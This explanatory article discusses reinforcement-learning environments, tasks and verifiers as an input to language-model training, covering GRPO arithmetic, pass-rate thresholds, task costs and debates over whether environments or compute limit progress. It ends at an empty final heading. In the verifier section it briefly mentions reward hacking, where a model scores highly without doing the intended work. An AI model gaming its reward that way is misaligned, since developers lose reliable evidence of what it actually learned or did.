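# Reinforcement learning environments and verifiers as a scarce input to AI training

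## What environments, tasks and verifiers are

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the system towards the ones that scored well. The technique is older than language models, and the programs that mastered chess and Go relied on it. Since late 2024, the companies that build large language models have made it a major stage of training, mostly using tasks whose results a computer can check, such as math problems with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Researchers call training on such tasks RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

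Unlike earlier training, RLVR needs tasks, software settings in which a model works on them, and programs or judges that score the result. In a January 2026 article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain call the creation of these materials a key bottleneck for AI capabilities. Their article draws on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build the materials. Other observers think the limit is computing power, or how badly trained skills carry over to unfamiliar work, and some regard better environments as one more part of an existing trend. Much of the disagreement stems from what happens when a model attempts a task and gets a score.

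### Learning from text and learning from scores

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of text. The right answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to write questions or mark answers. A web page of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand small corrections to the model.

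In RL the model writes the text itself and is scored afterwards, so there is no reference text to compare it with word by word. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both imitation and RL with one formula. Training changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to make each token more or less likely, and a coefficient sets the direction and strength of the change. When the model imitates a written example, the coefficient is 1 for every token, so each token becomes more likely. In RL the coefficient depends on the score and can be negative, which makes the token less likely. In the simplest version of RL, every token in an attempt gets the same coefficient, however good or bad the individual steps were.

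Attempts can be long. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later paper from the same company, reports allowing up to 65,536 tokens per answer late in the training of one model. An early mistake in such an answer receives the same credit as the later insight that corrected it.

### One coding task, step by step

Suppose an open-source library for handling dates returns the wrong weekday in leap years. A user reports the bug on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and a maintainer later fixes it. To turn this into a training task, a developer takes the repository (the project's files and their history) at the commit, or saved version, just before the fix. *SWE-World* (2026) describes such a task as a repository, a commit, a problem statement and a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code works correctly. Some of the tests fail at that commit and should pass once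 the model has repaired the bug correctly. Others already pass and must still pass after the repair, which ensures that the model hasn't broken other features they cover, such as time zones.

The code also has to run, and setting that up takes work. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) counts an execution environment as valid when it is a Docker container (a sealed package of system software and files) in which the project installs from its source and its test suite passes with few or no failures. Old code tends to break with newer libraries, so the paper's tool makes the installer pick versions released no later than the code's commit date. Without a working environment, a fix for a reported bug can't be tested by running the code. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) released 2,438 tasks with working environments and tests, alongside 64,689 raw GitHub issues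 without them.

The model then reads the problem statement, lists the files, opens the one that computes weekdays, writes a script to reproduce the error, changes a line and runs the script again. After each action, the container returns some output, and the model chooses its next action based on everything so far. The attempt ends when the model submits a patch or reaches a limit on steps or time. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

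The scoring program applies the patch and runs the designated tests. *SWE-World* sets the reward to 1 only if all the required tests pass, so a patch that fixes nine out of ten failing tests gets the same reward as an empty one. The developer then resets the container, lets the model try again from the same starting point, and repeats this until there is a group of scored rollouts to update the weights with.

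An environment is the setting in which the model acts. It consists of the actions available to the model and the files, software or simulated world that respond to them. A task is one assignment within that setting, with a prompt, a starting state and a verifier. The verifier, also called a grader, is whatever scores the model's attempt, or rollout. The pass rate is the share of a model's rollouts on a task that the verifier accepts.

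*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), gives the formal counterpart, a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a rule for what the model observes, and a reward function (with a discount factor for later rewards). "Partially observable" means the model never sees the whole state. In the date library, it sees only the files it opens and the output of the commands it runs.

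Unit tests are one kind of verifier. *PhoneWorld* (2026), which builds imitation phone apps, checks either the model's final answer or the records left in the app's database. A Sudoku verifier can check the rows, columns and boxes without a stored solution. For work with no single right answer, such as medical advice, developers ask another language model to judge the result against a rubric. Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI recruited more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for one health test. Verifiers also differ in what they can inspect. *Veritas* (2026) separates the record of the model's actions from the state of the environment before and after, and points out that a verifier cannot run if it is written to read evidence it will not receive. Every kind of verifier is open to some degree of reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without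 doing the intended work.

The simplest tasks may need no environment. Most math problems require only a question and an answer to check against, because the model uses no tools.

### How scores change the model

The best-documented way to turn a group of scores into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and *DeepSeek-R1* made famous. The model attempts the same task $G$ times and receives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each rollout then gets an "advantage", a measure of how it did compared with its siblings:

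$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Say the model tries the weekday bug 16 times and passes 4 times. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the passing rollouts more likely and those of the failing rollouts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability very far in one update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

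Only the comparison within the group affects the advantages, so scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 would leave every advantage unchanged. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores failures as −1.

If all 16 rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The advantages then make no token more or less likely, and the model learns nothing about the bug from the computing time spent on the 16 attempts. The same happens if all 16 pass, because the model learns from the contrast between successful and failed attempts.

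Groups in which almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong still provide a training signal, and GRPO weights them rather heavily. If one answer in 16 passes, it gets an advantage of about +3.87. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small in such groups. The bias can be useful for hard tasks because a rare success counts for a lot, but it does nothing for a group with no successes.

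It is less certain how far this applies to the leading labs, because they do not publish their algorithms. Patel and AJ expected them to stay with variants of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, which compares each reward with a prediction from a second network instead of with the other rollouts. The problem largely remains with this method, because once the second network has learned to predict failure on a task the model always fails, reward minus prediction is also close to zero.

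### Why tasks must be hard but solvable

A group of rollouts contributes nothing to training if they all fail or all pass. If the model passes a task with probability $p$ and the $G$ rollouts are independent, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all pass with probability $p^G$. At a pass rate of 2%, 64 rollouts all fail about 27% of the time ($0.98^{64}$), and 128 rollouts about 7.5% of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 rollouts per question, which would all fail about 72% of the time at that pass rate. It trained on 32 questions per step, so if all of them had been this hard, about 23 would have contributed nothing.

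*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many rollouts a developer should expect to need if they keep sampling until a group has at least one pass and one failure. At a pass rate of $p$, the expected number is $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which is 3 when the pass rate is 50% and climbs steeply as the rate approaches 0% or 100%.

| Pass rate | Uniform groups, 16 rollouts | Uniform groups, 64 rollouts | Uniform groups, 128 rollouts | Average rollouts until a mixed group |
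|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 28% | 100 |
| 2% | 72% | 27% | 7.5% | 50 |
| 5% | 44% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8 |
| 70% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8 |
| 90% | 19% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 10 |

The rules of thumb in Barber and Denain's interviews fit this arithmetic fairly well. Several interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A 64-rollout screen is noisy and would reject more than a quarter of tasks whose true pass rate is 2%. A builder who wants to keep those tasks has to pay for more rollouts.

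At the upper end, one interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The task still provides signal at that point, since the table shows that nearly every group at 70% is mixed. Presumably the model has less left to gain from it, and the computing time would be better used on a harder task. These thresholds are the habits of a few practitioners, some of whom sell tasks for a living, and no interviewee cited an experiment to support the exact numbers.

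A pass rate of zero raises a different problem, because the task could be either very hard or broken. The bug report may leave out a detail that the tests require, or the container may lack a library. One founder in the interviews would accept a task at 0% only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which generates tasks for models working at a command line, includes a reference solution with each task to validate the design. A builder may still want some tasks at 0%. One interviewee described a mix of tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%, expecting that progress on the easier ones would help the model eventually solve the hardest.

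The pass rate depends on both the task and the model, and a small change in either can shift it substantially. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports on Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment from the data company Turing. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions named each calendar by its identifier, and about 40% when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. On the model side, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes training a 14-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on bugs in full repositories. The model still did not learn after training became stable, so Verma switched to distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one.

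Developers can partly deal with uniform groups in software. *DAPO* samples more tasks than it needs and discards those whose rollouts all passed or all failed. This raised a model's score on AIME, an American high-school math competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain among the paper's five changes (they were added one after another, so the order may matter). But the discarded rollouts still use computing time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this method is most likely to discard the hardest tasks, which confines training to tasks of medium difficulty, and proposes giving hard tasks more rollouts instead. Developers can therefore use more computing power to make up for less well-chosen tasks. The last column of the table shows how much more they need, with a task the model passes 2% of the time taking about 13 times as many rollouts to yield a mixed group as one it passes 30% of the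 time.

The band also moves as the model improves. *DAPO* reports that the share of tasks the model always solved kept rising during training. A set of tasks that suits a model one month is partly used up the next, so training needs a continuing supply of harder tasks rather than a one-off purchase.

The difficulty of the weekday bug is fixed, but for some kinds of task a program can keep generating new and harder problems. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 programs that each generate problems of adjustable difficulty, such as sorting lists, which can always be made longer. They raised the difficulty whenever the model got 90% right at the current level.

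### From math problems to office software

OpenAI started the current wave in September 2024 with o1, a model trained by large-scale RL to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME exams with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* published a training recipe that used exact-match checks for math, test cases for competition code, and GRPO. Its first model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during RL, without first imitating worked solutions. By the end of that year, the researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR "the de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Tasks expanded from single answers to work with tools, web browsers and whole code repositories. Barber and Denain found that math might be shrinking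 as a share of demand and that office work was growing fast, with tasks such as filing expense reports, building pivot tables, and updating customer records in copies of commercial software. Their interviewees also wanted longer tasks that run across several applications. In October 2026, *WorkFactory* and *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) both addressed how to produce large amounts of training material for this kind of professional work.

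Developers can also use the same materials outside RL, either to test a finished model or to collect successful rollouts and train another model to imitate them. Imitation needs only one good rollout from a task, while RL needs a mix of successes and failures. One startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Vendors often cannot see how customers use what they buy, though, and one founder thought that labs behind the frontier used imitation more.

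### Loose terminology

People in the field use "environment" and "task" inconsistently. In traditional RL, the environment includes the reward function, and a task is just a particular starting state. *TRACE* (2026) defines an environment as something that contains a set of tasks, while in *ARISE* (2026) each task specifies its own environment. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public exchange for environments, used to define an environment as a dataset of tasks, a scoring function and a harness (the program that connects the model to its tools). In 2026 it began separating the tasks and their scoring from the harness and from the machine on which everything runs.

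The number of tasks per environment also varies by domain. A simulated spreadsheet application may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one, because setting up another repository is relatively easy.

Confusion between these terms matters most when people count environments. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* advertises more than 365,000 environments, but its own table lists them as tasks in 23 collections. Zeng and colleagues have 400 environments, each of which can generate unlimited problems. By the definitions used for the weekday bug, the larger figure counts tasks and the smaller one counts task generators, so comparing them doesn't show which supply is bigger.

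## The case that environments are the scarce input

The view that environments limit AI progress rests on four claims. RL produces much of the recent improvement in AI models. RL works only on tasks that a model can solve some of the time. The internet has a vast amount of text but few tasks that come with a way to score them. People therefore have to create the tasks, and good ones take a long time to make. If all of this holds, a lab that buys more chips without getting more and better tasks will waste much of the money.

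### Recent gains and the missing corpus

OpenAI's models are the main evidence for the first claim. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) state that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. They attribute 18 months of improvement entirely to post-training (everything after pretraining) and more computing power for RL. They also say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a good deal from larger pretraining runs over the same period, so RL wasn't the only source of progress. The OpenAI case also doesn't show what was limiting RL, because the company was adding computing power and buying large volumes of training data at the same time.

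Models have also improved unevenly, in a way that fits the argument. Willison quotes an April 2026 remark in which Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, gives two explanations for why they have improved most in certain areas. The first is that these areas have rewards a program can check, such as whether unit tests pass, while writing is much harder to judge. The second is that these areas are worth more to business customers, so the labs assign more people to them. The two explanations are hard to separate because programming has both advantages.

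The second claim is that a model uses up its supply of suitable tasks as it improves, which follows from the arithmetic of group scoring. *EnvHarness* (Lee, 2026) describes existing environments as hand-built, static and "quickly left behind" as the agent trained in them gets better.

The third claim, about where such tasks could come from, appears in an August 2025 post by Karpathy, which Kellogg (2025) copies in *Bluesky Thread*. Karpathy divided the history of language models by the material they needed. Pretraining needed internet text, and the next stage needed conversations, which companies hired contract workers to write. RL needs environments, and he writes that the core problem is again getting a "large, diverse, high quality set" of them.

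Kevin Lu's 2025 essay *The Only Important Technology Is the Internet* argues from history that researchers credit too much of AI's progress to inventions such as the transformer (the network design behind language models) and too little to data. The internet was enormous and varied, it covered skills at every level from beginner to expert, and it kept growing because people wanted to use it for their own reasons. RL has no counterpart, and Lu would rather researchers look for one than refine the algorithms. Barber and Denain cite Lu when they call scaling environments a key challenge for further progress. *There are no new ideas in AI*, a Freethink essay by Jack Morris, who was working on RL at Meta in 2025, similarly ties each milestone of the field to a data source that researchers had not used at scale before: labeled images, then the web, then human ratings, and most recently verifiers.

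The internet supplies some scored tasks because programmers publish their tests along with their code. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub. It kept those that resolved a described problem, came with tests and could be run, which left 21,336 tasks, just under 5%. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, for its V3.2 model. But accountants and lawyers do not publish tests with their work. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of the field, notes that a typical benchmark for agents that use tools has between a few dozen and a few hundred handwritten tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

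Morris (2025), in *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, accepts that RL is short of data and proposes a way around the shortage. Predicting the next words of a web page is a task with a checkable answer, so a model could reason before it predicts and be rewarded based on how well its prediction matches the page. This would turn the whole web into RL material. If it worked at scale, the third claim would fail. One obstacle Morris lists is that many words are trivial to predict and others are impossible however long the model reasons, which is the problem of uniform groups again. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, tested a similar idea, but only on a small set of math questions.

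### Why good tasks take so long to make

Mechanize, which builds software engineering environments and sells them to AI labs, is the most prolific advocate of this view. In a published account of how its engineers work, the company reports that one engineer owns each task from idea to delivery, and that a typical task takes about a week even though coding agents write most of the code. It says that having the idea and writing a first verifier are usually the easy parts, and that most of the week goes into repairing the verifier, which may give different scores to the same work or penalize a model for lacking information it had no way to get.

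One faulty verifier checked for a parameter name that the prompt never mentioned. In another task, the prompt asked the model to push its work to the main branch. The model copied the repository and pushed to the main branch of the copy, but the verifier checked the original and gave it zero. An engineer finds such faults by reading transcripts of many attempts and working out why each one failed. The attempts are long, and each repair requires new attempts, so adding people doesn't speed up work on a single task very much.

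Less concrete work is even harder to score. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, give the example of a lawyer, whose skill includes arguing convincingly and winning in court. No short script can score that. They conclude that the bottleneck is experts' tacit knowledge, meaning what they can do but have never written down, and that labs will need specialists to work full-time on environments for months. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) also argues that designing rewards for complex environments takes substantial human expertise, which limits how far training with them can scale.

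Barber and Denain's interviewees point instead to management and quality control. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher at a newer lab worried about how to motivate contractors and how to tell whether they were handing the job to a language model. Another researcher complained of buggy imitation websites and a "large amount of useless bad environments". On this account, the scarce input is an organization that can produce many tasks without letting quality drop, not experts or even environments. A lab could presumably build such an organization faster than it could train new experts.

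### The cost of running a task

The argument becomes quantitative in Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which Mechanize published in August 2025. They begin with the length of a rollout. In their experience, an attempt at a leading-edge task already took about 100,000 tokens, and lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so they assume 500,000 tokens for the near future. For the price of a token they use Grok 4, a model from xAI that cost customers $15 per million tokens of output. They assume 64 rollouts per task:

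$$\frac{500{,}000 \times \$15 \times 64}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

This is the computing cost of using one task in one training run. Labs reuse tasks in experiments as well as in final training, and Erdil and colleagues assume five uses, which brings the lifetime cost to $2,400. With 100,000 tokens, the cost over five uses is $480, which matches their statement that labs were already wasting resources if they paid much less than about $500 for a task. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models and would move away from procedural generation and cheap contract work.

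Several of the inputs are open to question. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 16 rollouts per question, not the 64 that Erdil and colleagues attribute to that model's training, and using 16 would cut the result to a quarter. The price matters as much, and Erdil and colleagues treat the $15 list price as the true cost because the lab could have sold the same capacity to customers. That is right if customers would have bought the extra capacity at that price. Otherwise the lab gives up only the cost of chips and electricity, which is normally below the list price.

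| Assumptions | Cost per run | Cost over five uses |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per rollout | $96 | $480 |
| 16 rollouts | $120 | $600 |
| Computing at one-third of list price | $160 | $800 |
| 16 rollouts at one-third of list price | $40 | $200 |
| 10 million tokens per rollout | $9,600 | $48,000 |

The last row is more realistic than it may seem. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert put rollouts for math and code at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and reported that people were discussing 1 million to 100 million for the next generation of RL. At those lengths, the computing cost of a task would far exceed $2,400 even after a large discount. The calculation leaves out the cost of updating the weights and running the containers, but it prices every token in the transcript as model output, although some are text that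 the container returned.

The figure of five uses is also a guess. Kourabi and Patel report that labs buy imitation websites once and reuse them for later models, which supports the assumption. But a site can remain useful longer than the tasks set in it, because a task that the next model always solves is no use for training that model. The calculation is best read as a range from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands, depending mostly on how long the rollouts are.

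### Whether tasks and computing power are complements

Erdil and colleagues infer what a lab should pay for the task from its $2,400 computing cost. Their inference relies on the claim that data and computing power are complements, so that each is worth more when the lab has more of the other. They compare pairing $2,400 of computing with a $100 task to putting "cheap tires on a Ferrari". They expect spending on each task to rise in proportion to its computing cost.

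A small model shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that running a task costs $c$ over its lifetime, that building it costs $q$, and that its training value grows as $q^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A lab that spreads a fixed budget over many such tasks does best by maximizing $q^{\alpha}/(q+c)$, the value it gets per dollar. The maximum is at

$$q = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,c$$

So the best price rises in proportion to the computing cost, as Erdil and colleagues predict. How high it is depends on $\alpha$, which measures how much better a task gets when its builder spends more. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the spending makes a task about 41% more valuable, and the lab should pay the full $2,400. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, doubling the spending adds only 7%, and the best price is about $270. If $\alpha$ is 0.04, the lab should buy the $100 task. Erdil and colleagues give no measurement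 of $\alpha$. They assume that returns to quality are fairly steep, as their conclusion requires. This is plausible, since a faulty verifier can ruin a week of work.

Besiroglu and colleagues argue from history instead. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, used more computing power in training than GPT-3, yet it could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. They attribute the difference to the training data. This is good evidence that a large computing budget can't make up for the wrong kind of data, but it has little bearing on whether one $2,000 programming task is more useful than twenty $100 ones.

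Compute can partly substitute for good tasks. Developers can run extra rollouts on hard tasks, or discard groups of rollouts that all receive the same reward. Both methods use a lot of compute, and neither fixes a task whose verifier rewards the wrong thing. But because they work to some extent, compute and good tasks are not strict complements.

Spending figures don't show whether environments are the scarce input. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and compare that with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Their interviewees put most tasks at $200 to $2,000, somewhat below the forecast, which still had seven months to run in January 2026. Low spending could mean that labs see little value in expensive tasks. It could also mean that they would buy more good tasks but can't find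 them, because an established industry sells computing capacity in almost any quantity and no comparable industry sells tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by how fast it could produce tasks of the required quality.

### Rebuilding existing software

Two months before making the cost argument, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) published *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, which proposes a way to get tasks in bulk. They compare RL in 2025 with language models before GPT-3, when developers had to train a separate model for each narrow use. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples because its training text was large and varied. The three founders expect RL to produce similarly adaptable models once labs train across thousands of diverse environments.

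Barnett and colleagues measure the amount of training material by how long a person would need to work through it. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 math problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each, working without a break. Its RL training used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Raising that a thousandfold, to roughly the scale of the largest pretraining runs, would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks if the lab kept the same number of rollouts per task and passes over the data. They round this to 10,000 years and call the estimate uncertain because a lab that ran more rollouts on each task would need fewer tasks.

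Writing that much by hand would be unaffordable at the prices in the cost argument. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or 11 million eight-hour tasks, which would cost about $26 billion at $2,400 each. Barnett and colleagues themselves compare building RL tasks one at a time to having to write the whole pretraining corpus before training on it.

Their alternative is replication training, in which a model rebuilds existing software. The task builder writes a detailed specification of a program, such as a command-line tool that encrypts files. The model writes its own version from the specification, and the verifier runs both programs to check whether they behave identically. Because the original program defines correct behavior, the builder doesn't need to invent a solution or a standard of quality. Small tools would come first, followed by websites, professional software and games.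 Barnett and colleagues expect this training to teach models to read long instructions closely, notice and correct their own mistakes, and keep going on projects that would take a person months.

The method does not provide a ready-made verifier. Two programs can agree on every tested input and differ on others, so the builder still has to write thorough tests, which Barnett and colleagues concede takes "substantial engineering effort". They also admit that programmers rarely have to copy software exactly. Exact copying removes the decision about what to build, and they doubt that it would teach management or planning outside software.

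The proposal is also in tension with the cost argument. In June 2025 the three founders thought the breakthrough would come from drawing on a huge stock of existing software. In August they expected labs to favor "a more labor-intensive build process" with individually crafted tasks. Both views can hold if replication supplies the volume and experts supply the tests. But then the tests are the scarce input, and the abundance of software on the internet helps less than the comparison with GPT-3 implies.

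### Sellers and others

Mechanize makes its money from the shortage that its essays describe. Its job advertisement, *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer*, offers $300,000 a year, or about $6,000 in salary per task for someone who completes one a week. To cover that, Mechanize needs customers who will pay thousands of dollars per task, and it predicts in its essays that they will. Prime Intellect also has a commercial interest. *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Sequoia Capital's interview with two Prime Intellect staff, presents building environments as "the new data labeling". These interests don't make either company wrong, and both see more of the work than most outsiders, but their forecasts of high prices deserve less weight than their descriptions of what goes wrong with a verifier.

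People who do not sell environments often agree about the shortage, but in weaker terms. Barber and Denain call it "a key bottleneck", not the only one, and part of their evidence comes from founders of startups that sell environments. Kourabi and Patel say that RL still lacks an equivalent of the internet and that most tasks must be built from scratch, but they credit the gains so far to increased computing power. Academic papers make stronger claims. *State2State* (2026) states that RL with verifiable rewards has moved the bottleneck from expert demonstrations to the construction of tasks and rewards. It also proposes a way to train agents on goals drawn from the environment itself, which gives its authors a reason to emphasize the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) calls scarce data "a critical bottleneck", but it counts limits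 on the number and length of rollouts as data scarcity, and those are largely limits on computing power.

Karpathy's support for this case is the most qualified. In the August 2025 post that welcomed environments, he also called reward functions "super sus", or highly suspect, and doubted that people learn intellectual skills through RL at all. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*, he still expected RL to keep growing and thought it better than imitating human answers. In the long term, he is betting on learning methods that nobody has yet invented, and on environments as the place where models will use them. If he is right, labs will still need environments after they stop using RL, but the verifiers that take up most of an engineer's week at Mechanize may matter much less.

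## The case that computing power and sparse feedback are the limit

A rollout can use a lot of computing power and still end in a single score. Even with unlimited good tasks, a lab would therefore get little information per dollar spent running them. Some researchers think this limits RL more than any shortage of environments does.

### How much information a score carries

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford quantified the problem in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A model that picks from 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing which one comes next. For most of pretraining the model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that it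 learns about 3 bits per token.

A pass/fail score provides at most 1 bit of information for a whole rollout. Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable rollout length for early reasoning models, and guesses a million for tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two. That works out to at most 0.0001 bits per token in the first case and 0.000001 in the second. He concludes that, for the same computing time, RL gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information to learn from than pretraining.

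One bit is the best case. If the model passes with probability $p$, a score carries at most the binary entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a pass rate of 50%, the score carries exactly 1 bit. At 2%, the low end of what Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept, the first term is 0.113 and the second is 0.029, so the score carries about 0.14 bit. The model nearly always fails such a task, so there is little to learn from another failure. Over a rollout of 100,000 tokens, 0.14 bit is 1.4 millionths of a bit per token.

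In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this with supervised learning, in which the model sees the right answer. If the model had assigned that answer probability $p$, seeing it provides $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, so less likely answers provide more.

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass/fail score | Bits per million tokens, at 100,000 tokens per rollout | Bits from seeing the answer |
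|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 4.7 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

When the pass rate is above 50%, a score gives a model more information than the correct answer does, but Patel thinks this makes RL look more competitive than it is. Scaling laws suggest that going from a pass rate of 0.001% to 0.01% takes about as much computing power as going from 1% to 10%. For most of the climb from such low pass rates, a score provides almost no information, so that part of the training has to be done by pretraining.

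*Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) measures how useful a task is by the variance of its score, $p(1-p)$, and uses this to decide which tasks should get more rollouts. Like entropy, the variance peaks at a 50% pass rate and is zero at 0% and 100%.

Longer tasks yield less information per token, because one score has to cover more tokens and the model has more chances to fail. Suppose a model passes a 100,000-token task half the time, so that each score carries one bit. If a builder chains ten such tasks into one that requires all ten to succeed, the pass rate falls to about 0.1% and the score carries about 0.011 bit over a million tokens. That is about 900 times less information per token. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the drop is probably less steep. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who points out that a model training on projects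 that last a month would learn only one bit from each.

If RL teaches a model so few bits, a small set of weights should be able to hold them all. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested this with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The smallest add-on for an 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million weights. RL on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each could supply at most 320,000 bits, and training the add-on worked as well as training the full model. When the company trained models to imitate large sets of written examples, small add-ons ran out of capacity and did worse than full training. These results fit the bound, but they would also fit a base model that already had most of the skill and needed only a small adjustment.

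### What more computing power buys

A month after the first essay, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) turned from theory to OpenAI's published charts. Two of them plot o1's score on the AIME math exam, one against computing power for RL training and the other against computing power for inference (running the finished model, in this case for longer on each problem). A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that RL training needs a 10,000-fold increase to match a hundredfold increase in inference. A later chart roughly agrees, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training. Ord's figure is rounded up, since straight lines through these numbers give about 4,000 and 7,400.

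Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, which earlier research equates with about 1,000 times more inference compute. By the same two-for-one rule, RL would need a millionfold increase in compute to produce a similar jump. That figure is uncertain because it depends on a long series of rough estimates.

Labs could keep scaling RL despite such poor returns because they started from almost nothing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the RL stage of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Multiplying that by ten would add only about a third to the total. But xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had caught up with pretraining, and from that point another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5.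 In his October essay, Ord expected the industry to get one more tenfold increase in RL with little effect on total compute, but in the November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allows for a hundredfold.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord estimates slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Ord's November version partly answers this with a labeled copy of the o1 chart, which confirms the hundredfold range. The more serious objection is that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was cheap. Epoch AI expects that returns have improved since then, largely because tasks and environments have become better and more varied.

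The information argument also doesn't fully explain the slopes. If RL were 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining at every stage, its curve on a logarithmic chart would sit further to the right but rise just as steeply. For the curve to be flatter, efficiency has to fall as training goes on, which could happen if rollouts get longer. If their length grew in proportion to the number already completed, total compute would grow with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute would produce only 10 times the rollouts, which would halve the slope.

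Too few tasks could also flatten the curve, because a model that keeps practicing on the same problems eventually learns those problems instead of the general skill. Labs had good reason to add computing power first while it was cheaper than adding tasks. OpenAI's charts cannot separate the effect of too few tasks from that of sparse feedback, so they don't settle whether the company was short of computing power or environments.

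### A controlled study of RL compute

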